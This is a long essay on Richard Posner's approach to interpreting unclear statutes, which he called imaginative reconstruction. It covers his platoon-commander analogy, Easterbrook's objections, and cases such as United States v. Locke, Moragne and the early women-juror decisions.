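For the first step, Posner singled out committee reports and the speeches of a bill's sponsors as evidence. The congressional staff surveyed by Gluck and Bressman also valued such records. Both Democrats and Republicans regarded legislative history as the most important tool of interpretation after the text, and 92 per cent said that it was useful to courts. A judge who ignores it will miss a good deal in some fields, such as appropriations, where most of a bill's key directives are in the legislative history.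 But congressional staff write much of this material, so they are not neutral about its value. They also said that they use it to communicate with government agencies, other members of Congress and the public, so a sentence in a committee report may be there to please a constituency.

Related statutes need similar care. Different committees draft different laws, and sometimes different parts of the same law, and the staff said the committees do not reliably use a word in the same sense. A related statute may therefore be decent evidence of the policy Congress was pursuing in a field but poor evidence of what it meant by a particular word.

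Posner began with the statutory text but had little patience with judges who stop there. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), he used *Riggs v. Palmer*, the case of the murdering heir, to attack the argument from plain meaning. He objected that judges who look only at the words exclude the fact that creates the doubt. Summers (1991), in *Judge Richard Posner's Jurisprudence*, replied that this is a crude picture of ordinary language, because speakers take a great deal for granted and a competent reader of the wills statute may assume that the legislature did not mean to reward murderers.

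Summers's reply defends ordinary meaning by incorporating much of what Posner wanted, because a reader who asks what the legislature took for granted is already thinking about the legislators. Summers's other arguments are harder for Posner's approach to accommodate. Legislators vote on the words of a bill, and most never see the committee reports. Citizens plan their affairs around the published law. A judge who overrides the ordinary meaning because of unenacted records may rule against people who followed the statute as written. Posner's procedure requires the judge to consult those records but gives no separate weight to the people who could not have been expected to read them.

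### The values of the period

Posner thought it would be foolish to assume that legislators of the 1930s shared the doubts about big government and regulation that were common when he was writing, or to judge a 1920s statute by later ideas about conflicts of interest. He said it was not a judge's job to update a statute to reflect present values.

Suppose a statute of the 1930s gives an agency power over "transport companies", and sixty years later a new kind of delivery business appears. A judge who thinks regulation usually does more harm than good will be inclined to read the phrase narrowly. Under Posner's procedure, that judge has to ask what a Congress with much more faith in regulation would have done, and will probably have to let the agency regulate the business. The procedure applied to Posner himself, who was one of the country's best-known sceptics about regulation. Hand had likewise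 considered the outlook of the Congress of 1940 in *Fishgold*.

Describing the mood of a period is easier than working out what it implies for a dispute. Every Congress of the 1930s included members who hated the New Deal, and some of its supporters wanted to spare small firms. A judge needs to know the attitudes of the legislators whose votes carried the bill, and a general history of the decade may contain little about them. Period values are most useful for ruling out readings. A judge can use them to show that a reading depends on an opinion almost nobody held at the time, but can seldom use them to choose between two readings that people of the time could have accepted.

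### "Restraint of trade" and the age of thirty-five

Legislators may care how judges interpret a statute as well as what result they reach. Posner told judges to look for signs of how the legislators wanted the statute read, and admitted that this was in some tension with his advice to consider the values of the period in which it was enacted.

Posner's example of a grant of freedom was the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American statute against monopolies and cartels, which forbids contracts "in restraint of trade". Congress took the phrase from the common law. Judges had long applied it to agreements such as a shopkeeper's promise not to compete with the buyer of the shop, and had decided case by case which restraints were acceptable. He inferred that Congress wanted courts to keep developing the idea as they develop the common law. If so, a judge applying the Act to a modern pricing agreement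 may use economic knowledge that nobody had in 1890 and need not follow the values of that year's legislators.

His example at the other extreme is the US Constitution's requirement that a president be at least thirty-five years old. The framers presumably wanted presidents to be mature. A judge who considered only that purpose might admit an unusually wise candidate of thirty-three, or might raise the minimum to forty-five because people now live longer and grow up later. The wording rules out both. The framers could have required "mature judgment" and left others to decide who had it. They chose a number instead, which anyone can check against a birth certificate, and a court that adjusted it would reopen the disputes about maturity that the number was meant to prevent.

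Most statutes lie between these examples. Posner thought detailed requirements were a sign that the legislature wanted little judicial adaptation, especially if it had been unhappy with how the courts had handled the subject before. That is sensible, because a legislature that has just taken a subject away from judges is unlikely to want them to reshape it. The Sherman Act is a less certain example than it looks. Congress may have used "restraint of trade" because it wanted judges to keep developing the idea, but legislators also borrow old legal phrases to keep their settled meaning. A judge cannot tell from the phrase alone which Congress intended, and so needs evidence from the debates or from how courts were applying the phrase at the time.

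### Following a compromise

Hand had left open whether a judge should follow a statute's compromise or its purpose. Posner held that a judge who can discern the terms of the compromise should enforce them, not the aims of one side.

Posner illustrated this with statutes that forbid some conduct but do not say whether victims may sue. If Congress left out a right to sue because opponents of the bill blocked it, judges should respect the omission, since adding the right would give supporters something they had failed to win. If Congress simply forgot, or assumed that courts would supply the usual remedies, judges should supply them. Because the text is the same in both cases, judges have to look to the bill's history for the answer. For the same reason, Posner distrusted the canon that remedial statutes should be read broadly, which is similar to Chase's argument for the veteran in *Fishgold*.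 A broad reading favors those who wanted the statute to go further, even though its limits may have been a concession to those who did not.

On this point Posner disagreed with Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two Harvard professors whose teaching materials, *The Legal Process*, shaped how American lawyers thought about statutes. *The Making of The Legal Process* (Eskridge and Frickey, 1994) recounts how the materials circulated in a "tentative edition" of 1958 and how a publisher decided to print them decades later. Hart and Sacks told judges to presume, unless the contrary was unmistakable, that a legislature consisted of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably. Posner shared their interest in purpose but thought the presumption too generous to legislatures, which often pass laws to satisfy an organised interest or buy off an opponent. For example, established barbers might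 promote a law that requires a licence to cut hair, in order to keep out competitors. A judge following Hart and Sacks would tend to treat the law as a health measure and might excuse a newcomer whose methods are hygienic. A judge following Posner, with good evidence of the bargain behind the law, would make the newcomer get a licence. That result is less attractive but closer to what the enacting legislators would have wanted, and a judge who sets out to reconstruct their wishes has to include the ones that are not admirable.

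Posner's rule works for bargains that the parties finished, but legislators often compromise by leaving the point unclear. In Gluck and Bressman's survey, 99 per cent of the staff said that the need for consensus produces ambiguity in statutes. If the two sides could not agree on whether victims may sue, and settled on words that each could read in its own way, the judge can see that they compromised but has no agreed terms to follow.

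### When the search finds nothing

When a case has no discoverable answer, Posner allowed the judge to consider what would make the law work well, such as whether one reading is more predictable, requires less investigation of the facts, or leads to fewer lawsuits. The judge may also consider the public interest more generally. Posner insisted that a judge who does this should recognise that he is making law and no longer carrying out the legislature's decision.

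This fills the gap in Hand's advice to stop when in doubt. Posner's judge can admit that the evidence has run out and then give a practical reason for the choice, which critics can challenge on its merits. The admission also protects the rest of the method, because if judges call every answer a reconstruction, even those they had no evidence for, nobody can tell which decisions came from the legislature.

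The fallback matters more the more often the search fails, and Posner's emphasis shifted toward consequences. In the 1990 book he suggested that "maybe the best thing to do" is to estimate whether the consequences of a reading will be good. He still gave reconstruction priority, writing that if it works "that will be the end of the case", but he now said this in passing, within an approach that starts from consequences. Summers objected that this gave too little weight to the enacted words. Manning (2007), in *Statutory Pragmatism and Constitutional Structure*, found two styles in Posner's judicial opinions. Posner first defended flexible readings as a better way to decode the instructions of a busy and error-prone Congress, and later as a proper use of the judge's own power to bring moral values and practical concerns into the law. Manning is a textualist and would prefer neither, but he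 thought the later account described more accurately what courts do. If he is right, judges who speak of what Congress would have wanted are often using Posner's fallback without admitting it.

### Whose preferences does the judge find?

A danger of imaginative reconstruction is that judges will ascribe their own preferences to the legislators, as Hand had warned on the radio. Posner replied that an irresponsible judge will twist any method to reach the result he wants, and that a stupid one will do so without noticing. He thought an honest and reasonably intelligent judge would do better with imaginative reconstruction than with the canons.

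The first half of this reply is true of judges who cheat. But the reply also implies that unconscious bias is a failing of stupid people and that changing the method would make little difference. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, give reasons to doubt both. They surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester, using ambiguous statutes from real Supreme Court cases. One statute added prison time for anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug offence, and the defendant had offered to trade his gun for cocaine. The students first said which outcome they preferred as a matter of policy, leaving the text aside, and then interpreted the statute, leaving their preferences aside. Some gave the reading that they themselves thought best fitted the ordinary meaning, some gave the one that best fitted the drafters' intent, and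 some said how ordinary readers of English would understand the words.

The students were intelligent and had been told to be neutral, but they found it very hard to keep their preferences out of their readings. Their readings tended to follow the outcomes they wanted, both when they interpreted the text for themselves and when they considered the drafters' intent, which is the question closest to Posner's. Their preferences had less influence when they had to say how ordinary readers would understand the words.

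The experiment did not test Posner's whole procedure, though. The students had only the statute, the facts and each side's position, so they may have had nothing but their own opinions from which to guess what the drafters wanted. Posner's judge has committee reports, earlier drafts and the history of the period, any of which might contradict the answer he would like. Stating a policy preference first may also have made the students more likely to stick to it.

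Judges may be better at this than students are. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, and the students' answers did so only modestly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not, although the judges were as culturally divided as the public. This supports Posner's confidence in a competent judge, and it is a reason not to assume that results from first-year students apply to judges. But Kahan and colleagues looked for the influence of a person's general outlook, while Farnsworth and colleagues asked what each student wanted to happen in the particular case. A judge whose politics don't affect his reading may still let sympathy for a defendant, or a belief that a sentence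 is absurdly long, influence his view of what Congress would have wanted.

Posner compared his method only with the canons, and the law students' results suggest that the question about ordinary readers is a stronger alternative. But a judge who adopts that question to escape bias gives up part of what Posner was looking for. Ordinary readers can say whether swapping a gun for cocaine counts as "using" it, but they have no special knowledge of whether the Congress that passed the law, if told about the swap, would have wanted the dealer to spend extra years in prison.

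## The platoon commander and the duty to act on an unclear order

In 1983 Posner explained how a judge should look for the legislators' answer when a statute is unclear. He said less about why the judge should look for one at all, when it would be simpler to tell the parties that Congress had not dealt with their case. He gave his reason in a lecture, *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution* (Posner, 1986), where he compared a judge with an unclear statute to an officer in battle who has received only part of an order.

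The comparison rests on the idea that a statute, unlike a common-law doctrine, is a message from people with authority over the judge. Someone who receives an unclear message normally asks the sender to repeat it, and Posner noted that courts occasionally try this, for example by hearing legislators testify about an Act they passed. He did not recommend the practice, which is usually impossible anyway, and his example concerns what the receiver should do when he cannot ask the sender.

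### An order that breaks off after "Go"

The commander of the lead platoon in an attack finds an unexpected enemy pillbox, a small concrete fort, in his way. He can go straight at it or try to get round it to the left. He radios the company commander for instructions. The company commander answers "Go", but the rest of the message is garbled. The platoon commander radios back for clarification but cannot get through.

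The platoon commander might decide to do nothing until the radio works again. Posner thought this would be wrong, although it looks like the cautious choice. The part of the message that arrived shows that the company commander wanted the platoon to get past the pillbox. The platoon commander does not know which of the two routes his superior chose, but his superior would surely rather he take either one than let the attack fail.

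Posner put judges in the same position. Legislators are their superiors, and statutes are orders that judges must obey when they are clear. When the passage of time has made an order unclear and nobody can ask what it meant, a judge who refuses to act is as irresponsible as the officer who sits down in front of the pillbox. Posner told judges to ask what the legislators would have wanted them to do, just as an officer asks what the company commander would have wanted him to do if communications failed.

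Hand wanted to know how Congress would have dealt with the office porters or the embroiderers. Posner's officer asks the slightly different question of what his superior would want from a subordinate who cannot find out what the order meant. He can answer that ("use your judgment and keep moving") without knowing whether to go left. The example is therefore a good argument for acting, but it doesn't help him choose a route. For that, the officer has to consider the ground, the enemy and his training, and a judge has to go back to the kinds of evidence Posner listed in 1983.

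### What the example takes for granted

The platoon commander knows what the attack is for. Without that knowledge, he could learn very little from the word "Go", since the whole order might have been "Go back" or "Go no further until dark". He can discount these possibilities because his company is attacking and he had asked about two ways forward. Judges often know less about the aim they are supposed to advance, or, as with the Delaney Clause, they know the aim but not what Congress would have sacrificed for it.

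The radio is also dead, and the fight may be over before anyone repairs it. If the officer could get through, guessing would be reckless, as it would be for an AI agent that can ask its user. Judges are somewhere in between. They cannot ask Congress what it meant, but Congress can read their decision and change the law for later cases. That change comes too late for the people in court, and Congress may have no time to make it. Still, the possibility gives an undecided judge some reason to prefer a reading that Congress could easily correct.

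If the platoon commander waits, the attack will fail, and his company commander has no reason to want the platoon to stay where it is. A court cannot wait in the same sense, because if a judge declines to apply an unclear statute, the party relying on it loses. Whether the legislators would have seen that as a failure depends on how content they were with the way things stood before the statute. Some may have been quite content and agreed to the statute only because it changed so little.

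Posner also assumed that the wrong route would be no worse than staying put. Suppose the route the company commander wanted is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, but the other route leads into another platoon's fire and does harm of 10. An officer who is right half the time gains nothing, on average, by acting. If the harm is 40, he has to be right four times out of five to break even, since 0.8 × 10 equals 0.2 × 40. A subordinate's duty to act is strongest when a mistake would do little harm and inaction would do a lot, and Posner's example assumes both.

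### Is a judge like a lieutenant?

Posner anticipated several objections to the comparison, including that the government has no chain of command like an army's. He replied that armies and business firms are less unified than they look on paper, and that communications break down in combat at least as badly as they do between a legislature and the courts. This addresses the objection that armies are too orderly to be a fair comparison, but not the doubt that judges are subordinates at all. Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers of the Constitution, expected judges to soften unjust laws as well as apply them. Posner rejected that role and admitted that his theory depended heavily on seeing judges as properly subordinate to legislators. The pillbox example illustrates that view, but someone who does not already hold it has no reason to accept the comparison.

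Judges and legislators may also want different things. A statute may reflect nothing more than an interest group's political strength, and the judge who has to apply it may think it a disgrace. Posner pointed out that officers do not always share their superiors' goals either. He said that judges have promised to advance "the peaceable and orderly governance of the United States", which includes making an honest effort to carry out laws they dislike. That promise is a good reason to obey a bad statute but little help in interpreting an unclear one, because either reading is usually compatible with peaceable and orderly government. The officer can choose a route because he knows a much more specific goal, such as which hill his company is trying to take. In discussing real cases, Posner relied on the aim of the particular statute, so the judge is again only as reliable as his account of that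 aim.

Another worry is that an officer who cannot make out his orders will do whatever he thinks best, which a judge should not do. Posner answered that a lieutenant is subordinate to his army's doctrine as well as to his commander, and should not invent a new way to fight. "Creative and willful are not synonyms," he wrote. A judge can imagine what someone else would have done without imposing his own wishes. This answer is convincing for an army that trains its officers to deal with pillboxes, but the closest thing judges have to a field manual is the canons of construction, most of which Posner thought useless. He also conceded that policy matters more as a provision gets murkier, so judges have the least doctrine to restrain them when a statute is least clear.

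The last objection is that Congress addresses most statutes to officials and private people, so perhaps they should decide what to do when the order is garbled. Posner replied that Congress addresses the judge too, and that a trained and disinterested reader is well qualified to make sense of a bad message. But unlike the platoon commander interpreting "Go", the judge reads the message after others have acted on it, and has to consider anyone who planned his affairs around its literal meaning.

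### Easterbrook's rule: leave the matter alone

Frank Easterbrook, who taught with Posner at Chicago and later joined him on the appeals court, thought that judges, unlike the platoon commander, often should decline to act when their instructions are unclear. He opened his article "Statutes' Domains" (1983) by asking when a court interprets a statute and when it instead holds the statute inapplicable. *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, a later discussion of the article, raises the question of why a litigant who is going to lose should care which the court does. One answer is that an inapplicable statute leaves everything else in force, including private contracts, the common law and the laws of the states.

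Easterbrook's rule, as Posner quoted it, was to declare a statute inapplicable unless it "expressly addresses the matter or commits the matter to the common law". The Sherman Act was his example of a statute that hands a subject to judges. Under other statutes, a party who wants an advantage has to find it in the words and loses if they are unclear. Easterbrook argued that people's own arrangements should stand unless the law expressly displaces them, and that judges who apply the spirit of a statute evade the Constitution's obstacles to new laws. He also argued from the way legislatures vote, which raises the separate problem of whether a body with many members has an answer for judges to reconstruct.

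Posner thought the rule would sharply reduce what legislatures can achieve. Legislators work under time pressure and are not elected for their foresight, so if statutes cover only what they foresaw, many will be obsolete within a few years. The framers of the Constitution distrusted legislatures, but they did not make statutes expire with the Congress that passed them. Posner called the presumption in favour of private arrangements ideological. He added that a rule based on a statute's words does not always keep the statute narrow. If a town forbids vehicles in the park and a veterans' group installs a working tank there as a war memorial, the words seem to make the veterans criminals. Posner guessed that Easterbrook would avoid this result by finding the ban unclear in context, but a judge who considers context to decide whether a text is clear has already started asking what its authors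 were concerned about.

According to Posner, the two men really disagreed about whether anyone can reliably carry out another person's unclear plans. Easterbrook did doubt this. In a talk on legislative history, Easterbrook (1994) said that judges can give a case only brief attention and tend to hear in the debates what they prefer to hear. But he also argued, in *Judges as Honest Agents* (Easterbrook, 2013), that judges "are not authorized to engage in the exercise" of working out what Congress would have done, and he quoted a 1991 Supreme Court opinion that called an argument of this kind a profound mistake about the Court's role. Better evidence would not answer this objection, because even a judge who knew for certain how Congress would have voted would be enforcing a vote that Congress never took.

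The pillbox example does not settle this dispute, because Posner designed it so that inaction is a failure. Easterbrook's position looks more sensible in a slightly different case. Suppose that a town council orders its road crew to widen Mill Lane, and the crew finds that the lane continues under another name past the town boundary marked on its map. Nobody would call the crew irresponsible for stopping at the boundary until the council had voted on the rest. An unforeseen case is more like the pillbox than the lane if the legislature started something that will fail unless someone finishes it. The judge has to find out whether it did from the statute and its history.

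### One day late

Posner tested his approach on real decisions, and the hardest for his opponents was *United States v. Locke* (1985). By the 1970s, prospectors had staked millions of mining claims on federal land. Many had been dormant for decades, and the federal government had no list of them. In 1976 Congress required every claim holder to register with the Bureau of Land Management and then to file a document each year "prior to December 31". Missing a filing counted as abandoning the claim.

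The Lockes owned ten claims near Ely, Nevada, and earned more than $1 million from them in one year by selling gravel and other building materials. They sent their daughter to the Bureau's local office, where staff told her that they should file in Reno on or before 31 December 1980. They delivered the papers by hand on that day. The following April the Bureau told them that their claims were void because they had filed a day late. Most miners could have staked the same land again, but a 1955 Act had closed federal land to new claims for common building materials, so the Lockes stood to lose their business permanently.

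The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, in opinions that FindLaw reproduces. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the words plainly required filing by 30 December, as the Lockes' lawyer had conceded. He said that all deadlines are arbitrary, and that if the Court excused a filing one day late, it would have no principled reason to refuse one ten days late. He distinguished between filling a gap that Congress had left and "rewriting rules that Congress has affirmatively and specifically enacted". The Court left open whether the bad advice from the Bureau's staff might prevent the government from taking the claims.

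Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the date was a drafting error. The same section required a miner to file an affidavit of work performed "on a detailed report", which makes sense only if "on" is a misprint for "or". The Bureau had published a pamphlet in 1978 giving the deadline as "on or before December 31". Nobody could suggest a reason for cutting the last day off the year, and the government admitted in its brief that the earlier date might have been the result of careless drafting. Stevens used imaginative reconstruction when he wrote that he had "no doubt" Congress would have chosen the end of the year "if its attention had been focused on this precise issue". He also cited letters from the Bureau's offices about other miners who had made the same mistake. The Utah office alone had cancelled well over 1,400 claims in about four years because the holders had filed on 31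 December.

Posner agreed with Stevens and found another slip in the section. Congress had set one rule for claims staked "prior to October 21, 1976" and another for claims staked "after October 21, 1976", so read literally, the section had no rule for a claim staked on that day. He was not worried about the miner who files on 1 January, because that miner would have missed the natural deadline of the end of the year. Nobody had relied on the earlier deadline, for instance by taking over the Lockes' supposedly abandoned land.

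Marshall's best evidence on the other side was a list of at least fourteen federal provisions that used the phrase "prior to December 31". Stevens answered that eleven of them concerned single dates that had already passed. The list is ambiguous anyway. If drafters often write "prior to December 31" when they mean the end of the year, they may have made the same mistake fourteen times. But some drafters chose the words with care. Congress had forbidden the President to hand over the Panama Canal "prior to December 31, 1999", and the treaty with Panama ended at noon that day. The phrase alone does not show whether the author of the mining provision was careless, and the misprint a few lines away is better evidence.

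After the decision, Posner gave a second version of his military example, in which the whole order arrives and is clear, but is clearly wrong because of a mistake in transmission. The platoon commander might, for instance, be told to go round the pillbox on the right, where there is a cliff. Posner compared the Supreme Court to an officer who carries out such an order as received. He was now asking for considerably more than in the first example, because an officer who corrects a complete order, unlike one who fills in a missing word, overrules his superior's words on his own belief that they are mistaken. American courts have a doctrine that authorises a judge "to ignore a statute's plain words" when they would produce an absurd outcome (definition quoted in Prakash, 2026). But a deadline of 30 December is odd rather than absurd, and miners who knew about it could meet it. Posner therefore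 needed a test that would let judges correct the date without letting them correct whatever they disliked.

### Fists, trivial appeals and slow judges

The Federal Employers' Liability Act makes a railway liable when one worker injures another through negligence, and it removes most of the defences that railways used to have. But it does not mention a worker who hits a colleague on purpose. At common law, an employer would have been liable for some deliberate injuries of this kind, but the Act replaced the common-law rules, so on a literal reading the victim was left with nothing. The Supreme Court held in 1930 that "negligence" covered deliberate wrongs as well. Posner approved, because Congress had passed the Act to increase what injured workers could recover, and he could not imagine why it would have wanted to distinguish a worker struck on purpose by a colleague from one injured by accident.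 The legislative history also contained no sign of a deal between the railways and the unions on the point. This is his most persuasive example, because on the literal reading an Act for the benefit of railway workers would have taken away a right that the victim already had.

Posner's bankruptcy example is weaker. Until 1978, the law let litigants appeal against any order a district court made in a bankruptcy "proceeding", even before the case ended. A big reorganisation might produce a thousand such orders, many about timetables and the exchange of documents. The courts of appeals refused to hear appeals against "trivial orders", an exception with no basis in the statute's wording. Posner argued that without it, a flood of petty appeals would slow down bankruptcies, make them more expensive and distract judges from enforcing other laws. He is probably right that no member of Congress wanted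 that. But the wording was not a drafting error, and the judges who made the exception were reducing their own workload. A legislator of 1898, when Congress passed the Bankruptcy Act, might have answered that creditors need protection against district judges, and that appeal courts should hire more staff if they are too busy. Posner's case for the exception depends partly on how well it worked.

Posner took the opposite side on a rule of criminal procedure under which a court "may reduce a sentence within 120 days" after imposing it. Prisoners sometimes applied in time but lost their chance because the judge was slow. A number of courts avoided this by treating the 120 days as the deadline for the prisoner's application and allowing the judge a reasonable time after that to decide. Posner thought the motive was understandable but the reading was wrong, because it contradicted the rule's wording,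 which limited when the court could act. Holding judges to the limit also made sense because many missed it while waiting to see how the prisoner behaved in prison, which was a matter for the parole authorities.

The drafters may or may not have had this reason in mind, but for Posner it was enough that they could have. He asked how they could have made the rule any clearer if they did want to bind the judge. They could hardly have added "And we really mean it", because judges would then start to wonder about every rule that lacked such a phrase. This is a strong argument for obeying plain words, and it doesn't depend on what the drafters would have said about a particular prisoner. Legislators can control what happens only if readers usually take them at their word, so a judge who corrects them too readily makes it harder for them to give later instructions.

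### The longshoreman in a Florida port

*Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970) is Posner's example of judges going too far, although lawyers generally admired it. Moragne, a longshoreman, died in an accident aboard a ship docked in Florida, and his widow sued the shipowner, claiming that the ship was unseaworthy. She could have used the federal Death on the High Seas Act if he had died far out at sea, or state law if he had died in the coastal waters of almost any other state. If he had been a seaman, another federal Act would have applied. That left only the judge-made law of the sea, under which nobody could sue over a death. The Supreme Court noted that legislatures had been moving towards liability in such cases and changed the judge-made rule so that the widow could sue.

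Posner thought that the Court had in effect crossed out the word "High" in the Death on the High Seas Act. He also worried that such decisions would make limited bills harder to pass. A legislator who wants liability for only one kind of accident can reassure doubtful colleagues by pointing to the limits in the text. If courts treat a limited statute as a model for a general rule, that reassurance is worthless, and some members will vote against the whole bill. Posner also objected on policy grounds. American law had been moving from lawsuits over workplace accidents towards fixed compensation schemes, and longshoremen who could not sue might earn higher wages instead, enough to insure themselves against a fatal accident.

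The point about future bills is good, but the accusation that the Court rewrote the Act is overstated. The Court did not hold that the Act reached into Florida's ports. It changed a rule earlier judges had made, and Posner himself described judges as the legislators of the common law. He also did not ask why Congress stopped at the high seas, though his own method requires it. Congress may have expected the states to deal with deaths closer to shore. If so, it chose the limit but did not intend the gap in Florida, and legislators who heard about Mrs Moragne might have been glad to see a court fill it. Or Congress may have wanted each state to decide for itself, in which case Florida's law deserved respect. Posner said only that there was no evidence Congress had confined the Act to the high seas by accident. That is a sound reason not to extend the Act, but it does not establish what Congress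 would have wanted in a place it had left to others.

### Repairing an error without rewriting a choice

These cases suggest a formula, though Posner did not reduce them to one. A judge may depart from the apparent meaning of the words if nobody can offer a believable reason why the legislators would have wanted the literal result, and if the correction preserves every choice they did make. The reason need not be admirable. If the legislators had struck a bargain with the railways to keep deliberate injuries out of the Act, the injured worker would have lost.

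The second half of the test explains why Posner would move the mining deadline but not the minimum age for presidents. A flexible reading of the age requirement would undo the framers' choice of a fixed number. Congress also chose a fixed date for miners, but a judge who reads the deadline as 31 December keeps it fixed, almost certainly on the date Congress thought it had enacted.

An Air Force case that Posner mentions in a footnote passes the test easily. In 1948 Congress applied to the new service all the laws on military justice "now in effect". Those laws required the President to confirm certain sentences. Congress had just transferred that task to a council within each service, but the change had not yet taken effect. An airman named Stock argued that his sentence was invalid because a council had confirmed it instead of the President. The court rejected the argument because Congress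 had wanted the services to follow the same rules and had no reason to keep the Air Force under the rules as they stood on one day in 1948.

The test is less reliable when a judge must decide whether a reason is believable, because an ingenious person can find a reason for almost any limit. Congress might, for example, have set the mining deadline to spare the Bureau's clerks a queue on New Year's Eve. Posner accepted a reason for the 120-day rule without proof that its drafters had thought of it. If he had accepted a reason for the mining deadline as readily, the Lockes would have lost under his approach too. But the mining provision contained other mistakes, and the government itself doubted the date. Independent signs of carelessness are therefore more useful than a judge's failure to think of a purpose, which may only reflect the judge's ignorance of the subject.

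Judges also risk treating every limit on a statute's main aim as an oversight. Easterbrook (2017), in *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation*, cites the Supreme Court's 1987 warning against assuming that whatever furthers a statute's main objective must be the law. Congress wanted dependants of dead maritime workers to recover damages, but it also confined one of its Acts to the high seas. A judge who considers only the first of these aims will mistake the limit for an error.

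Posner's own reading of the Sherman Act does not fit the test easily. Congress outlawed "every" contract in restraint of trade, and the courts inserted the word "unreasonable" because almost any contract restrains somebody's trade. That looks like the repair of an obvious mistake, but the courts then made economic efficiency the goal of the Act, although some of its supporters in 1890 had wanted to protect small competitors from more efficient ones. In 1983 Posner had inferred from the phrase "restraint of trade" that Congress wanted judges to develop the law. By 1986 he found no evidence in the legislative history that Congress thought it was handing over issues it could not resolve, and he said that its ban on "every" such contract might seem intended to limit the judges. He still defended the courts, because Congress had passed a badly unfinished statute and they had completed it in a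 coherent way that served some of its purposes. He was right that this went much further than changing a deadline by one day, and that it is hard to approve of both this and *Locke*. But the courts' reading does not preserve every choice Congress made, since it keeps one of the aims that legislators had in 1890 and drops another.

### The deadline after the *Locke* decision

Congress has never corrected the date. The U.S. Code, in the text the Government Publishing Office certified in March 2026, still requires the annual filings "prior to December 31". The misprint also remains. The Code's editors note that "on" probably should be "or", but they have not questioned the date. Courts have continued to follow the decision. A federal appeals court relied on it in *Huntley v. Newmont Mining Corp* (2002), a dispute over seven mining claims in Nevada.

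Congress has not objected to the 30 December reading in four decades, but its silence is better evidence that few members read the section than that they approve of it. In all that time Congress has not fixed the word "on" either, which nobody thinks it meant.

In the 1990s Congress made the deadline much less important by introducing an annual fee for mining claims, which replaces the old filings for those who pay it. The provision's history on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, shows that Congress first made the fee due "on or before August 31" and later "on or before September 1". Including the last day in the new deadlines mildly supports Stevens, because it suggests that legislators think in terms of the final day of a period. Marshall could have answered that it shows they know how to include that day when they want to.

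The old deadline still applies to some miners. The Bureau of Land Management's *Annual Maintenance and Assessment* explains that a miner with ten claims or fewer may qualify for a waiver of the fee. The Lockes, who had ten claims, would have been just within that limit. Miners who use the waiver must still file a yearly record of their work by 30 December, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile gave them in February 2026. The Bureau had begun sending annual reminders by the time of the Supreme Court's decision, and it now gives the date as 30 December instead of repeating the words of the Act, so fewer miners should be misled. But miners who know the date can meet it whether or not it began as a mistake.

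The fee provision also contains an unusually clear example of someone repairing an order that was complete but wrong. Congress amended the provision in six Acts between 1998 and 2009 but each time named the wrong text to change. The Code's editors made each change where it belonged, "to reflect the probable intent of Congress". No one could have wanted the amendments to fail, and the editors did not have to choose between competing aims. Posner wanted the Supreme Court to do the same in *Locke*, though in that case someone stood to lose a gravel business.

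### Only time can tell

Posner did not think a judge could prove an interpretation of an unclear statute correct. He said the only test was the test of time, which is also how people come to agree on the value of art and of statesmen's achievements. A decision that later judges overrule or ignore has failed. His clearest success was the exception for trivial bankruptcy orders, which attracted no criticism that he knew of. When Congress rewrote the bankruptcy law in 1978, it abolished appeals against non-final orders altogether.

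His most famous example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that racial segregation in public schools violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Posner thought the decision was right, even inspired, but that nobody could have demonstrated this in 1954 from the words of the guarantee or from what its framers wanted, since many of them would have accepted segregated schools. By 1986, in his view, the decision had passed the test "triumphantly". He did not count it in the decision's favor that the Supreme Court may have been looking for a new role after losing its old one as the protector of economic liberty, because that had no connection with the enterprise the framers had begun.

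Whether a decision lasts is a poor test of whether the judge carried out the legislature's order. When later generations accept a decision, they show that it suits them, and they may have no idea what the enacting legislators would have said. In 1985, for example, the rulemakers changed the 120-day rule to allow what the disobedient courts had been doing, yet Posner still thought those courts had been wrong to do it. *Locke* has survived for more than forty years, and the Supreme Court went on to elaborate the right to sue that it had created in *Moragne*, so two decisions that he criticised have done well by his own standard of survival over time. A platoon commander can find out afterwards what his superior said after "Go", but judges who reconstruct the wishes of a past Congress can almost never check their answer in that way.

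## What the imagined legislators are assumed to know

Even if a judge could question the dead legislators, he would first have to decide what to tell them. In *Cabell*, Learned Hand in effect told the legislators of the 1920s about a second world war. In *Fishgold*, he treated the Congress of 1940 as ignorant of the same war, and this helped to decide the case. The question "What would they have wanted?" has no single answer until we specify what the imagined legislators know and exactly what the judge is asking them. The problem is easiest to see in a group of American cases about whether women who had just gained the vote could sit on juries.

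### Women on the voters' list

Many states had statutes, passed when only men could vote, that drew jurors from the people entitled to vote. In 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution gave women the vote throughout the country but did not mention juries. Since women could now vote, the words of the old statutes seemed to make them eligible for jury service too.

A Pennsylvania trial court threw out a murder indictment because a woman had served on the grand jury, and the state's supreme court restored it. In *Commonwealth v. Maxwell*, Schaffer (1921) relied on an 1867 Act that required officials to select jurors "from the whole qualified electors" of each county. He reasoned that general words in a statute apply to people and things that later come within them, so "electors" included anyone who joined the electorate after 1867.

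The Supreme Court of Illinois unanimously took the opposite view in *People ex rel. Fyfe v. Barnett* (1925), which Gillman, Graber and Whittington reproduce in edited form. Officials in Cook County had removed Fyfe from the jury list because she was a woman. The statute called for a list of "all electors" between twenty-one and sixty. Judge Heard held that words keep the meaning they had when the legislature used them. The state constitution allowed only men to vote at that time, so "electors" meant men. Heard also explicitly rejected imaginative reconstruction, writing that what the framers would have done if they had thought of such a case was "not the point in dispute".

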